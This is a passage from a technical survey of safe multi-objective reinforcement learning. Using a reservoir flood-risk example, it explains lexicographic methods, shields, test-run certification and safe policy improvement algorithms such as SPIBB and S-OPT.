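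The theorem assumes that the solver is correct. For stochastic policies in a known, finite model, linear programming gives an exact answer in polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, the problem is NP-hard, and the experiments used neural networks that could miss a solution. If the solver failed to find D in step 4, IPRO would rule out the region containing D and finish with an error bound of zero.

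IPRO has a repair procedure that corrects an earlier step when a later solution contradicts it. But in this case no later search would cover the region containing D, so nothing would trigger the repair.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades treasure against fuel, IPRO recovered the complete known front in every run with two of its three learning algorithms. Two methods based on weighted sums missed parts of it, as expected, because optimizing a weighted sum cannot find some of the solutions. In Minecart, a mining task with random outcomes, the weighted-sum methods came slightly closer to the full front than IPRO did. In a robot-arm task with four objectives, two versions of IPRO came closest, and the third did worse than both weighted-sum methods.

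IPRO often needed more training data than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time. The researchers also had to estimate the true front by combining the results of all the methods, so if every method missed a policy, the omission would not count as an error.

IPRO is still not safe to run on a real river. It sets the limits of its search by first looking for the worst possible value of each objective, which for flood risk means training a policy to flood the valley as often as possible. An engineer could supply the limits by hand, but the search for maximum power would still run A.

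### Putting safety strictly first

An operator who already knows which objective matters most doesn't need to compute the whole front. A lexicographic method can apply the ranking mentioned earlier, which compares policies on power only when their flood risk is the same. The reservoir agent then chooses C.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The adapted version estimates this value separately for each objective. In every state, it first keeps the actions whose estimated value on the top objective is within a small tolerance of the best. Among these, it keeps the best on the second objective, and so on.

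Unlike a safety constraint, the lexicographic method does not require knowing in advance how safe the system can be. If a wetter climate gave every setting a flood probability of at least 0.03, no setting would meet a limit of 0.02. The lexicographic agent would still find the safest setting, although that setting's flood probability might be unacceptable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink suitably. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. On a real river, that would mean running A infinitely often, and Skalse and colleagues do not claim that the agent is safe while it learns.

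The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. As printed, this condition rules out exact ties, but a second objective matters only when there is a tie, so the condition presumably refers to actions whose values differ. In the reservoir, the smallest difference in flood probability is 0.01, between B and D or between D and C. An operator who had to learn these probabilities would not know this difference beforehand.

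A second result covers any tolerance, but only for the two most important objectives. In the limit, the policy's discounted value falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.02, the reservoir agent prefers B to C, because B produces more power and has a flood probability within 0.02 of the best. But if the agent makes many decisions with γ = 0.9, these concessions can add up to as much as 0.2. To keep the total within 0.02, the tolerance would have to be 0.002.

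Other versions use neural networks and improve the policy by following gradients. Skalse and colleagues optimise the first objective, then the second, using Lagrange multipliers to prevent the first from getting worse. This method inherits the convergence guarantee of the single-objective algorithm it is built on.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses thresholds to decide when performance on one objective is good enough for the agent to work on the next. The paper warns that its algorithm may be sensitive to noise in the gradients. Rare accidents make this worse, because the basic version updates the policy after each episode. An agent running B would see no flood in 98% of one-season episodes, so it would learn nothing from them about how to avoid floods.

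### Learning requirements that never end

An agent can never finish meeting a requirement such as "the turbines run again and again, forever", so it never reaches a point where it has clearly earned its reward. Using a weighted sum or a strict ranking doesn't settle how to reward it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) convert several such requirements into one ordinary reward in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*.

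As in model checking, automata follow the agent's progress. A tracker records which requirements the agent has made progress on since it last tried to collect a reward. Each time the agent tries, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the recorded requirements. With probability ζ, the run continues and the tracker resets. An agent that can keep making progress forever is therefore certain to receive a reward eventually.

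The number ζ has to be close to 1. Suppose one policy runs the turbines hard and gets ten chances at the reward before wrecking them, while another has a 60% chance of keeping them running forever and otherwise never starts them. With ζ = 0.9, the destructive policy receives the reward with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, so the agent prefers it. With ζ = 0.99, that probability falls to about 0.10, and the agent chooses the other policy. Hahn and colleagues prove that every model has a threshold below 1, and that any ζ above it gives the right policy. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

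The weights on the requirements have the same problem. To give the first requirement strict priority, its weight must be at least 1 + 1/p times that of the second, where p is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of meeting any one requirement. If p is 0.01, the ratio must be at least 101. The experiments used ratios of 10 or 20, which worked on those problems but would not be large enough for every model.

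Q-learning also requires a discount factor close to 1. For a two-state model whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators up to 100, the general bound on this factor is within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of 1, too close for standard computer arithmetic to distinguish from 1. The bound covers the worst case, and a factor of 0.999 was sufficient in the experiments.

In one test, a robot had to patrol either of two pairs of fields forever, avoid hazards and reach a charger. When patrolling had top priority, the learned policy patrolled with probability 1 and avoided every hazard with probability 0.75. When avoiding hazards had top priority, the policy avoided them with probability 1 but patrolled with probability only 0.5. In another test, the agent learned to cross six of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, the maximum possible.

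Each of these runs took less than four minutes, although the hardest needed 700,000 episodes. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and used model checking to calculate how often the learned policies met their requirements. The results show that the method can find good policies, but an operator with an unknown river could not check the policies in the same way.

### Why no amount of data can prove "never"

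The convergence theorems for lexicographic and ω-regular learning describe what happens in the limit, but they don't specify how many episodes are enough. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that for many LTL requirements no such number exists unless the agent knows something more about the environment. A guarantee with a finite amount of data is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement.

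Suppose a dam has two gates and the valley must never flood. One gate is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood each season. The operator does not know which is which. After 10,000 seasons of testing, there is at least a 99% chance that neither gate has caused a flood, in which case the records contain no clue about which one is faulty.

If either gate were equally likely to be the faulty one, any choice the agent made from such records would be wrong at least half the time. The mistake is as large as possible, because using the safe gate forever avoids floods with probability 1, while using the faulty gate forever avoids them with probability 0. Collecting more data does not solve the problem in general, because for any number of seasons, there is a fault rare enough to stay hidden.

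The operator here can test every action as often as desired, unlike in the earlier example of the two valleys. The difficulty is that the future is infinite, so an event with even the smallest recurring risk is certain to happen eventually.

If an engineer can show beforehand that a faulty gate must cause floods with a probability of at least 0.001 per season, about 3,000 seasons without a flood are enough to rule out a fault with 95% confidence. This kind of knowledge would also help in choosing ζ for the ω-regular method, since ζ has to be large enough to account for the rarest relevant event.

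Discounted logics instead change the requirement by giving later events less weight, so a flood in the distant future counts for less than one next season. With a discount factor of 0.99, using the faulty gate forever lowers the score for staying dry by only about 0.0001, so picking the wrong gate is a negligible error by this measure. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) shows that if every part of a formula uses the same discount factor, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with discounted rewards, for which algorithms with finite-sample guarantees already exist.

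But the guarantee then applies to a weaker requirement. As with discounted costs, a policy can score well by pushing a disaster far into the future. A deadline such as "no flood in the next 100 seasons" is easier to explain to the people in the valley, and an agent can learn to meet it from finite data. However, it doesn't cover anything after season 100, so a policy can meet it and still leave the lake so full that the next spring melt must overflow it. The operator can address this by also requiring the lake to be low enough at the deadline for a known safe policy to take over.

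## Can a shield protect every choice of trade-off?

Most of the methods so far make a policy safe by how they compute or train it, so a new trade-off usually means computing or training again. A shield is separate from the policy and sits between the agent and the environment. It blocks or replaces any action that would break a safety requirement, whichever policy proposed the action.

### How a shield works

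Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in three steps.

1. An engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic and supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action.
2. An algorithm treats the two as a game. The environment may respond in any way the model allows, and the agent must never break the requirement. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can win however the environment responds.
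3. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these winning states.

This rules out irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

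Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. The first second is safe, since the level can reach at most 96 litres. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and if 2 litres per second flow in and none flow out, the level reaches 100, so the shield blocks the action. At 93 litres, the level can reach at most 99, so the shield allows the action.

The model gives ranges for the flows but no probabilities. It also leaves out the tank's heater, although the agent's task is to save heating energy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the requirement as long as the environment stays within the model. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

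The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. If it corrects choices, it has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn that the action it ranks highest is unsafe. The agent can record a correction as a punishment for the rejected action, or it can record the replacement's reward. With several objectives, recording the replacement's reward is better, because a punishment would have to go into one of the objectives and would distort the trade-off.

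### One shield for every preference

None of the three steps uses the rewards, so the operator can keep the same shield if the council decides it cares more about irrigation than power. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the requirement into the policy, which have to repeat their computation whenever the rewards change.

An agent can also train a separate policy for each of ten preferences behind one shield, and the guarantee covers every action it takes while exploring. Confidence in the guarantee doesn't fall as the number of policies grows, because the proof applies to actions regardless of which policy chooses them.

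Leaving out the rewards makes the model much smaller too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) tests shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. A full model must include which dots are left, and has about 10⁵⁰ states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the safety model needs only about 10¹² states. Likewise, a shield against overflow at the reservoir doesn't need to track how much power has been produced this year, even though a policy may depend on it.

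If the requirement is absolute and the model contains exactly the transitions that can occur, a policy is safe if and only if it uses permitted actions. The front that the agent learns with the shield is then the safe Pareto front, so shielding rules out no safe trade-offs. If the model also includes transitions that can't occur, the shield can block safe actions. For example, if at least half a litre per second always flows out of the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe because the level can't exceed 98.5 litres, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows for zero outflow.

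Absolute requirements are often too strict. In the reservoir example, an absolute shield permits only C, the one setting that never causes a flood.

### Permitting some risk

The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues permits small risks. For each action, model checking computes the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits action a in state s if

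δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. At δ = 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Comparing actions with the safest alternative ensures that the agent always has a permitted action, even in a state where every action is dangerous. But the rule fails in the reservoir example because C has a flood probability of zero, so every positive δ blocks all the other settings. If C were unavailable, the safest setting would be D, and a shield with δ = 0.5 would permit B but not E or A.

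Jansen and colleagues trained agents for 300 games of PAC-MAN. Shielding raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost, and from 4% to 40% with two. With four ghosts in a larger maze, neither agent won, but the average score was 340 with the shield and −129 without it. The shield accounted for only the next ten steps, too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a fork-lift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

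Shielding improved performance in these tests because agents that survived longer had more chance to learn. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. The researchers temporarily loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress, so the tests don't measure the protection that a fixed δ would give.

### Why a limit per decision isn't enough

A shield of this kind evaluates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely. If the shield permits a 5% risk at each of 20 steps, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

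Dividing the limit among the steps fixes this but is stricter than necessary. To keep the flood probability within 0.05 over 20 seasons, the shield could allow 0.0025 per season. Only C meets that limit, and it produces 40 units over 20 seasons. Running B for two seasons and C for the other 18 would produce 48 units with a total flood probability of about 0.04. To permit this, the shield has to track the risk the agent has already taken.

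*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) develops shields that do this and proves that they have a basic limitation. To see why, suppose the price of electricity is high or low with equal probability, and the reservoir's operator learns the price before choosing a setting. The probability of a flood, calculated before anyone knows the price, must be at most 0.05.

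An agent that runs A at high prices and C at low prices has a flood probability of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so it is safe. An agent that does the reverse is also safe, but one that always runs A has a flood probability of 0.10 and is not. When the price is high and the agent proposes A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at a low price. Blocking A may therefore interfere with a safe agent. If the shield permits A, it must block A at low prices, which interferes with the safe agent that runs A only at low prices.

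Absolute shields can both make every policy safe and permit every safe policy. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can do both.

This matters for multi-objective learning because the two safe agents may represent different preferences. A single shield can protect every trade-off, but it may also rule out some safe ones. The operator could build a separate shield for each preference, which is less convenient. The operator could also model-check each whole policy before running it, but then the agent could not keep learning freely behind the shield.

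### Shields that keep track of risk

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. For each choice, their optimistic shield calculates the extra risk over the safest alternative and multiplies it by the probability of reaching that point. It permits choices as long as the sum of these products is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. In the price example, A adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 at either price, so the shield permits A at both. The optimistic shield permits every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones.

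The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in every situation the run did not reach. It permits a risky choice only once the agent has been cautious enough to offset this assumed danger. In the price example, it assumes that the agent would have chosen A at the other price, so it permits only C. This shield makes every policy safe, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

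Saturated shields fall between these two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any further policy. A model can have many saturated shields. In the price example, one permits A at high prices and only C at low prices, while another does the reverse. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a procedure that approaches one.

The procedure starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then reviews a record of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, it computes the highest accident probability any policy could have if the shield also permitted that choice. It adds the choice to the shield only if this probability stays within the limit. The offline version uses existing records, while the online version adds choices after each run.

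The online version blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it in the next run. It can't safely update in the middle of a run. If it did, in the price example it would permit A at a high price in one run because it had not yet permitted A at a low price, and in another run it would permit A at a low price because it had not yet permitted A at a high price. The agent would then always run A.

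Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks with three kinds of agent and three limits per task. The table shows the results at a limit of 0.05 for agents that ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The δ-shield here is a variant that compares differences in risk instead of ratios.

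| Task | No shield | Absolute shield | δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a battery | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.049, 25% | 0.050, 26% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0, 16% | 0.050, 25% | 0.050, 26% |

In the battery task, the δ-shield had almost no effect and the agent greatly exceeded the limit. In the drone tasks, the δ-shield was about as strict as an absolute shield. The new shields stayed within the limit, but they still blocked about three quarters of the agent's choices in the drone tasks. At a limit of 0.2, the offline shield permitted 66% of choices in the smaller drone task. The comparison measures permitted choices, not rewards, so it doesn't show how much performance the agents would gain by training behind these shields.

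The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield, and the new shields never needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. These computing demands are modest for a dam that needs one decision a day. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. At one decision a day, recording that many steps would take 110 years, so the records would have to come from a simulator.

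Memoryless shields, which ignore history, are easier to store and can learn from fewer records because they treat all visits to a state alike. In the smaller drone task with a limit of 0.2, a memoryless shield permitted 24% of the same agent's choices, while the offline shield with memory permitted 66%. But for an agent that acted at random in that task, the memoryless shield permitted 81% and the shield with memory 72%, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history.

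### What shielding costs in power

Suppose the flood limit for a single season is 0.05. A shield that compares single actions with this limit blocks A and permits the other four settings. The operator can then produce at most 6 units, by running B, compared with 7.5 from the 0.375 mixture of A and B. Shielding single actions therefore reduces output by 1.5 units, or 20% of the achievable power.

The shields of Heck and colleagues can recover all of it. They check the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions, not just the action it draws. A run with only one decision has no other branches where the agent might have taken risks, so even the pessimistic shield permits the 0.375 mixture, which meets the limit exactly.

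But the agent has to find the mixture itself. If it proposes A with probability 0.38, the flood probability is 0.0504, and the shield replaces the entire proposal with C. Power then drops from about 7.5 units to 2. The agent must also give the shield its actual action probabilities, because a shield that received only the drawn action could not distinguish this mixture from a policy that always runs A.

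With two possible prices, the result also depends on the order in which the agent proposes its choices to the online shield. If the agent first proposes A at a high price, the shield adds that choice and has no risk left to allow at low prices. It then permits only C at low prices, so the agent averages at most 6 units. The 0.375 mixture at both prices would also have met the limit and produced 7.5 units.

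Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the choices that the procedure adds early on. In this example, a filter that rejects any proposal with a flood probability above 0.05 would keep out A and let in the mixture. It would also prevent an agent that cares more about income than power from using its whole risk allowance when prices are high. Even with shielding, somebody still has to decide between trade-offs by choosing which uses of the permitted risk the shield should allow.

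### When the agent sees only part of the state

A shield blocks actions based on the state, but sensors may not measure the state exactly. If the gauge on the water tank can be wrong by up to 2 litres, a reading of 92 litres could mean that the tank contains 94. The shield must then block the valve from opening, because it can only allow actions that are safe at every level consistent with the reading.

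In general, the shield keeps a list of all the states that are possible given the actions and observations so far, and allows an action only if it is safe from every state on the list. Updating the list requires knowing which transitions and observations can occur, but not their probabilities. The difficulty is that a model with only 37 states has more than 100 billion possible lists.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into smaller parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computes a shield for each part. The agent may take an action only if all these shields permit it. On a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. On a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while the divided version took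 1,605 seconds.

Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods can, but the model sizes they list support a smaller increase. In the task where an agent intercepts a robot, for example, the largest model grows from 9,690 states to 49,235, about five times as many. Their largest test was too big for them to build the full model, so its size is unknown.

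In the learning experiments, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either type of shield had none. During training, 90% of runs with a single shield and 75% of runs with divided shields reached their goal, compared with 25% without a shield. After training, 95% of runs with each type of shield reached their goal, compared with 40% without one.

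The theorem for divided shields states that no permitted sequence of actions can reach an unsafe state, but its proof does not show that a permitted action always exists. Each shield treats the border of its part as the end of the run, so it may let the agent cross into a neighbouring part at a point where an unsafe state is already unavoidable. The neighbouring shield would then have no safe action to permit. These shields also cannot permit small risks.

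### Who supplies the safety model?

Every guarantee in this section assumes that someone has supplied a correct model of the hazards. Critics can reasonably ask why an operator with such a model needs reinforcement learning, and how useful the guarantees are without one.

One reply is that a safety model can leave out most of what makes learning hard. An engineer may know the tank's capacity and the largest possible inflow without knowing how the water level affects the heating bill. An absolute shield also remains safe if its model includes transitions that can't occur, although it then blocks more than necessary. Checking the model is also more worthwhile with several objectives, because the same model works for every preference.

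This reply is weaker for probabilistic shields. Heck and colleagues assume the designer knows the whole decision process, including its exact probabilities. They leave it to future work to build shields from only the safety-relevant part of the process. An engineer can often name the largest inflow a pipe allows, but few could say whether B's flood probability is 0.02 or 0.03.

Another reply is to learn the model. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines shielding with a learned model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses shields for agents that learn from recorded data. Learning works best where observation is safe, as it is with ghosts in a practice maze. Learning how often A floods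 the valley would mean either letting floods happen or using a simulator that somebody else has to trust.

A shield can also detect some errors in its model. If 3 litres per second flow into the tank, the level rises faster than the model allows, and the shield's automaton registers the mismatch. But the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the mismatch as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. The engineer therefore needs to add an alarm or a backup controller that takes over when the mismatch occurs.

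## What can recorded data and test runs guarantee?

A shield requires a model of the hazards. Without such a model, an operator can still run a finished policy many times and count the failures. This works for any policy, including a large neural network, because the proof uses only the outcomes of the runs.

### How many test runs are enough?

If a policy fails in at least 5% of runs, the probability that it completes n independent runs without failing is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound drops to 0.05 or less once n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. If a policy completes 59 such runs without failing, the operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

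Applying this test to each policy separately does not certify a whole front. If 100 policies all have a failure rate of exactly 5%, about five will pass by luck. The operator can certify all 100 together by dividing δ = 0.05 equally among them, which allows each test an error probability of 0.0005. Solving 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.0005 gives n ≥ 148.2, so each policy needs 149 clean runs. The probability that any of the 100 certificates is wrong is then at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, whether or not the errors are independent.

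The number of runs per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Certifying 10,000 policies takes 238 runs per policy, but the total rises from 14,900 to 2.38 million runs.

Repeating a failed test causes the same problem as testing many policies. A policy with a 5% failure rate has a 63% chance of passing the 59-run test within 20 attempts.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many safe policies. Under the reservoir's flood limit of 0.02, the operator needs 149 seasons without a flood. Setting D has a flood probability of 0.01, half the limit, but it fails this test about 78% of the time. A longer test can allow some failures. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for pass-or-fail outcomes. This bound is valid for any number of runs fixed in advance,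 and it certifies the limit if there are 12 or fewer floods in 1,000 seasons. D passes this longer test about 79% of the time, but running D for 1,000 seasons on a real river would cause about ten floods.

For numerical results such as power output, Hoeffding's inequality requires only the range of possible values. If output ranges from 0 to 10 units, 600 seasons are enough to show with 95% confidence that expected output is no more than 0.5 units below the observed average. The inequality is inefficient for rare failures, because it also needs 600 failure-free runs to show that the failure rate is at most 5%, while an exact binomial calculation needs only 59.

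### Judging a policy without running it

A test on the real river exposes the valley to whatever the policy does. Records of an existing policy avoid this risk. In safe policy improvement, an algorithm receives a baseline policy and the data it produced, and returns a new policy that satisfies

ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ρ is the expected return and ζ is a tolerated loss. If the data do not support any change, the algorithm can return the baseline.

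*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) describes safety in this sense as a property of the learning algorithm, which must not return a policy that performs below a given threshold. The threshold matters as much as the confidence level. If the threshold is the performance of a baseline policy that floods the valley one season in ten, a new policy can flood it as often and still count as a safe improvement.

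Importance sampling is one way to evaluate a new policy from old records. It gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have made more likely. Suppose the operator has run A in 10% of seasons and B in the rest, and wants to evaluate the policy that runs A in 37.5%. Each season of A gets a weight of 0.375/0.10 = 3.75, and each season of B gets 0.625/0.90, or about 0.69.

The weights multiply over a run, so ten seasons of A in a row would have a weight of about 550,000, and one such run could dominate the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a result that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of a run.

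### Copying the baseline where data are thin

The alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities from the records, then look for a good policy in the estimated model. The danger is that an action tried once or twice may look excellent by luck. Laroche and colleagues give a number of visits that is enough to rule this out. If the data contain at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

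visits to every action in every state, the best policy in the estimated model is within ζ of the best policy in the real environment, with probability 1 − δ. Here V is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.01) = 80,000 and the logarithm is ln 819,200, or about 13.6. Their product is about 1.1 million visits per state-action pair. The 20 pairs together need about 22 million visits, which is about 60,000 years of records at one decision a day.

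Few baselines take every action that often. SPIBB, the algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, therefore makes the new policy copy the baseline's probability for an action wherever the data contain fewer than N visits to it. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N visits.

Suppose the reservoir's baseline runs A in 10% of seasons, B in 60% and C in 30%, and the records contain too few seasons of A. A new policy chosen to increase power must keep A at 10% but can raise B to 90%, which increases expected power from 5.2 to 6.4 units. The rule keeps A at 10% even if the few recorded seasons of A all ended in floods, so the new policy can inherit the baseline's risks. A variant lets the agent lower the probability of an action with too few records, but not raise it. It did better in most experiments but has no safety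 proof.

In the proof for the basic rule, the designer chooses N and then calculates the tolerated loss ζ from it. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of visits needed when ζ is fixed in advance, with the constant 32 in place of 8. In the example with ten states, this comes to about 4.4 million visits. Only the actions whose probabilities the agent changes need that many, which reduces the data required.

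In practice, SPIBB works with far smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 squares, repeating the data generation and policy training 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with large amounts of data. With a threshold of 20 visits, SPIBB stayed safe even on average over the worst 1% of its runs. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula would have required about 8 million visits per pair. The experiment supports the rule of copying the baseline, but the theorem does not guarantee safety at a threshold of 20.

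Later work has reduced the number of visits per pair that the theory requires for large problems. The term 2^|S| adds 0.69 to the logarithm for every state, so the required visits grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues break each transition with many possible outcomes into a chain of two-outcome steps. They use this chain only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same, but the required visits per pair then grow with the logarithm of the number of states.

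The improvement matters less for small problems. With ten states, the simpler formula would still give about 535,000 visits without the 2^|S| term.

### Protecting every objective separately

In the reservoir example, the new policy raised power to 6.4 units but also raised the flood probability from 0.022 to 0.028. SPIBB's guarantee covered only power. Protecting a weighted sum would not help either, since A still scores higher than B with a weight of 40 on flood probability.

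*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy is no more than ζ worse than the baseline on any objective. This probability covers all the objectives jointly, so the user does not have to combine separate confidence levels. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of the objectives. The weights express a preference among these policies, so a badly chosen weight does not loosen the ζ limit on any objective.

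Suppose the operator has plenty of data on A, B and C, so that ζ is negligible. The baseline produces 5.2 units with a flood probability of 0.022. If the council cares only about power, the best permitted policy runs A in 2.5% of seasons and B in the rest, which raises power to 6.1 units at the same flood probability. If the council cares only about floods, the best permitted policy runs B in 80% of seasons and C in 20%, which cuts the flood probability to 0.016 and still produces 5.2 units. Every other preference gives a result between these limits.

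The main algorithm, S-OPT, estimates the model from the data and solves a linear program in each state x:

maximise Σₐ π(a|x) q(x, a)

subject to Σₐ e(x, a) |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

and Σₐ π(a|x) Advₖ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every objective k

Here π_b is the baseline, q is the estimated long-run value of an action under the user's weights, and e is a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow. The condition with ε replaces SPIBB's all-or-nothing rule with a budget, so the policy can change a little where data are scarce and more where they are plentiful. Advₖ is an action's estimated advantage over the baseline on objective k, so the last condition rules out any change that appears to make an objective worse.

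This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective loses more than εV/(1 − γ) in any state. In the ten-state example, keeping the loss within 0.1 requires ε = 0.01. With 100 visits to each of two actions, the budget lets the agent move about 1 percentage point of probability from one action to the other, and with 10,000 visits, about 10 points. Moving all the probability takes 1.1 million visits, as under the basic formula.

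Extra objectives add very little to the margin of error, because estimating the transitions is much harder than estimating the rewards. For ten states and two objectives, the margin that covers both kinds of error is only 0.2% larger than the margin for the transitions alone. But each objective adds a condition that every change must meet. In experiments, S-OPT could still improve on the baseline with up to 17 objectives, but with more than that, returning the baseline became the best choice. The conditions also apply state by state, so they exclude a policy that gives up a little power in spring and gains more in autumn.

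The advantage condition also matters for the proof. S-OPT extends Soft-SPIBB, a single-objective algorithm. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that Soft-SPIBB's published safety proof is wrong. The proof assumed that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/γ at each step. But if a state leads at random to n others, each successor has about 1/n as much data, and the uncertainty is about √n times as large. At γ = 0.9, two successors are enough to break the assumption, since √2 ≈ 1.41 and 1/γ ≈ 1.11.

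Scholl and colleagues repaired the single-objective algorithm by adding an advantage condition, and S-OPT already has one for each objective. But they also adapted the original proof, while S-OPT's guarantee uses the original theorem unchanged, so its exact constants may not be correct. In experiments with the provably safe single-objective algorithms, they also found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

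### A test that can reject the new policy

Satija and colleagues also present H-OPT, a method based on importance sampling. It belongs to the Seldonian framework, a family of algorithms that let a user define unwanted behaviour and limit its probability. H-OPT trains a policy on one part of the data and tests it on another. For each of d objectives, it computes a lower bound on the policy's return at confidence 1 − δ/d. The policy passes only if every bound is at least as high as the baseline's recorded average for that objective.

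If the trained policy fails, H-OPT tries mixtures of it with the baseline, from 10% baseline up to 90%. If every mixture fails, it returns the baseline.

The algorithm tests up to ten candidates on the same data without dividing δ among them. In principle, this could make the error probability up to ten times higher than stated, although the increase would probably be smaller because candidates this similar tend to fail together. The experiments used Student's t-test, which assumes that average returns are normally distributed. A stricter inequality avoids this assumption, but Satija and colleagues found that it produced very conservative policies.

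The researchers compared the methods on randomly generated 10 × 10 grids, where an agent has to reach the opposite corner quickly and avoid pits. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal, and the data sets from 10 to 2,000 runs. A method failed if its policy took longer than the baseline or stepped into more pits. With δ = 0.1, S-OPT and H-OPT failed in less than 10% of cases with any amount of data. Maximising a weighted sum failed often even with the most data, and adding the advantage condition alone helped only when data were plentiful. After the researchers tuned its settings, S-OPT improved more than H-OPT on the same data, though it failed more often at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.1.

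The theorem is too loose to explain these results. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, it permits a loss equal to the largest possible value even at ε = 0.01, and ten times that at ε = 0.1. The low failure rates are evidence that staying near the baseline works on such grids, but the theorem does not usefully guarantee them.

### What can offline evaluation of a treatment show?

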